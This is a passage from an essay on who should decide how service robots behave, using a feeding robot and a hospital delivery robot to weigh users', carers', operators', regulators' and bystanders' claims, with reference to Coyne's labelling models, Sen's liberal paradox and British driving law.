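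The carer's opinion still matters because, in Coyne's terms, he supplies evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that small bites carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of choking per meal and large ones a 1 in 2,000 chance. Both sound negligible, but over three meals a day for a year, the chance of choking at least once is about 10% with small bites and 42% with large ones. She may well change her mind when she hears this. If she doesn't, and she understands the risk, the decision should normally be hers.

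The carer also has a say in his own work. If large bites mean he has to stay within reach throughout the meal, the user's choice takes up his time, and they need to agree on that. This still doesn't entitle him to set the size of the bites. But if the user has severe dementia and can't weigh the risk, somebody has to decide for her, and a carer who knows her habits may be the best person available.

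If a user and a carer disagree about bite size, engineers who trained the feeding robot on a mixture of their labels would settle the dispute without noticing it. The robot would probably learn to offer medium-sized bites, which neither of them asked for. Asking users and carers to judge the same recorded meals separately would show how often they disagree, and whether the carers expected the users' answers. An outside annotator would be a poor substitute for either, because video doesn't show details such as whether the soup is cold.

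### Giving each group part of the decision

None of the groups has a good claim to decide everything, so it is tempting to split the decision up. Coyne recommends something similar for language models, with separate labelling for each quality that designers want. For robots, a reasonable division would be:

| Part of the decision | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety | Legislators and regulators | The rule binds everyone, so it needs public authority |
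| Workmanship | Experienced operators | They can tell whether the robot did the job well |
| Comfort | The user | It is her body, home or journey |
| Risk above the legal minimum | A representative group of the people exposed | They run the risk without having chosen it |

British law already has something like the first part in its standard of the careful and competent driver. Operators' judgements of workmanship fit Coyne's evidence model, and a group of exposed people fits his authority model. A user's say over her own comfort fits neither model well, because she represents only herself.

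The main difficulty is that one variable can belong to several parts at once. Speed is the obvious case. In the hospital, it affects how far the robot needs to stop, how smoothly it moves, when the medicine arrives and how frightened the patient is. Suppose the robot has to travel 200 metres, and each group sets a limit:

- The regulator allows at most 1.5 metres per second.
- Operators say the robot steers badly below 0.3 metres per second.
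- The user wants her painkiller within five minutes, which requires an average of at least 0.67 metres per second.
- People with walking frames want at most 0.5 metres per second when it passes them.

No constant speed satisfies everybody, but the robot can vary its speed. If it spends 20 metres of the trip near people with walking frames, it can cover those at 0.5 metres per second and the rest at 1.2, and arrive in three minutes and ten seconds. Many conflicts over speed probably arise because people try to set a single speed when the groups care about different parts of the trip.

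Some conflict would remain, because during visiting hours the robot might be near somebody unsteady for the whole 200 metres. The trip would then take six minutes and 40 seconds, and the user would get her painkiller late. If the hospital can't send the robot earlier or have a nurse carry the medicine, one of the groups has to give way.

People can also disagree about which part of the decision an issue belongs to. The hospital may treat a robot passing half a metre away as a matter of comfort, while the patient considers it a risk. Whoever classifies the issue has a lot of influence over the result. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point about chatbots. Before anyone labels anything, somebody chooses which qualities to measure and whether to define them strictly or let annotators interpret them. People agree easily on words like "considerate"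 mainly because nobody has yet specified what they require.

Tesla's software shows how crude the sorting can be. When drivers take over from the car, they choose a reason from a menu, which in a spring 2026 version offered preference, comfort, critical or navigation. Teslarati's writer complains that he had to choose one even when nothing was wrong. He usually pressed "preference" when he took over to back into a parking space, which wrongly indicated that he disliked something the car had done. A driver who brakes because the car came close to a cyclist could reasonably press "comfort" or "critical", and the menu doesn't collect the cyclist's judgement.

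Sen found a deeper problem with dividing authority. In 1970, he proved that giving people control over their own affairs can conflict with what everybody wants. Imagine that Mary and Tom share a hospital room, and that the ward has one feeding robot to try out:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Staff feed both | Robot feeds Mary | Robot feeds Tom |
| Tom | Robot feeds Mary | Robot feeds Tom | Staff feed both |

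Mary dislikes the robot but thinks it would be worse for Tom, who chokes easily. Tom likes it and thinks Mary would gain most. If each decides whether the robot feeds them, Mary will choose the staff and Tom will choose the robot. But both would rather it fed Mary than Tom. Whichever option the ward picks, another ranks higher under these rules.

The ward can resolve this by ignoring what each of them wants for the other, and then the robot feeds Tom. That seems right here, because their opinions about each other's meals are nosy. But it would be wrong to dismiss as nosy a patient's wish for the robot to slow down in the corridor, since she might fall. Some cases lie between these two and are harder to judge, such as a visitor who can't bear to watch a robot feed his mother.

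Coyne admits that splitting up the labels doesn't determine how much weight each quality should get. He suggests applying his three models again to that question, so that designers, experts or representatives would set the weights. People could still disagree about which of these groups should do so, but it helps to know who is making the decision.

When a user's convenience conflicts with a bystander's risk of injury, the robot should usually keep to the bystander's limit, because the user chose the robot and can wait. This rule doesn't help when the user's need is also urgent. If the robot is carrying medicine for a patient having a seizure, slowing down to protect another patient puts the first in danger. In a similar case, British law lets an ambulance driver break the speed limit when keeping to it would hinder the job, but the driver can still be prosecuted for careless driving. Parliament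 made that exception, and neither the driver nor the patient can widen it.
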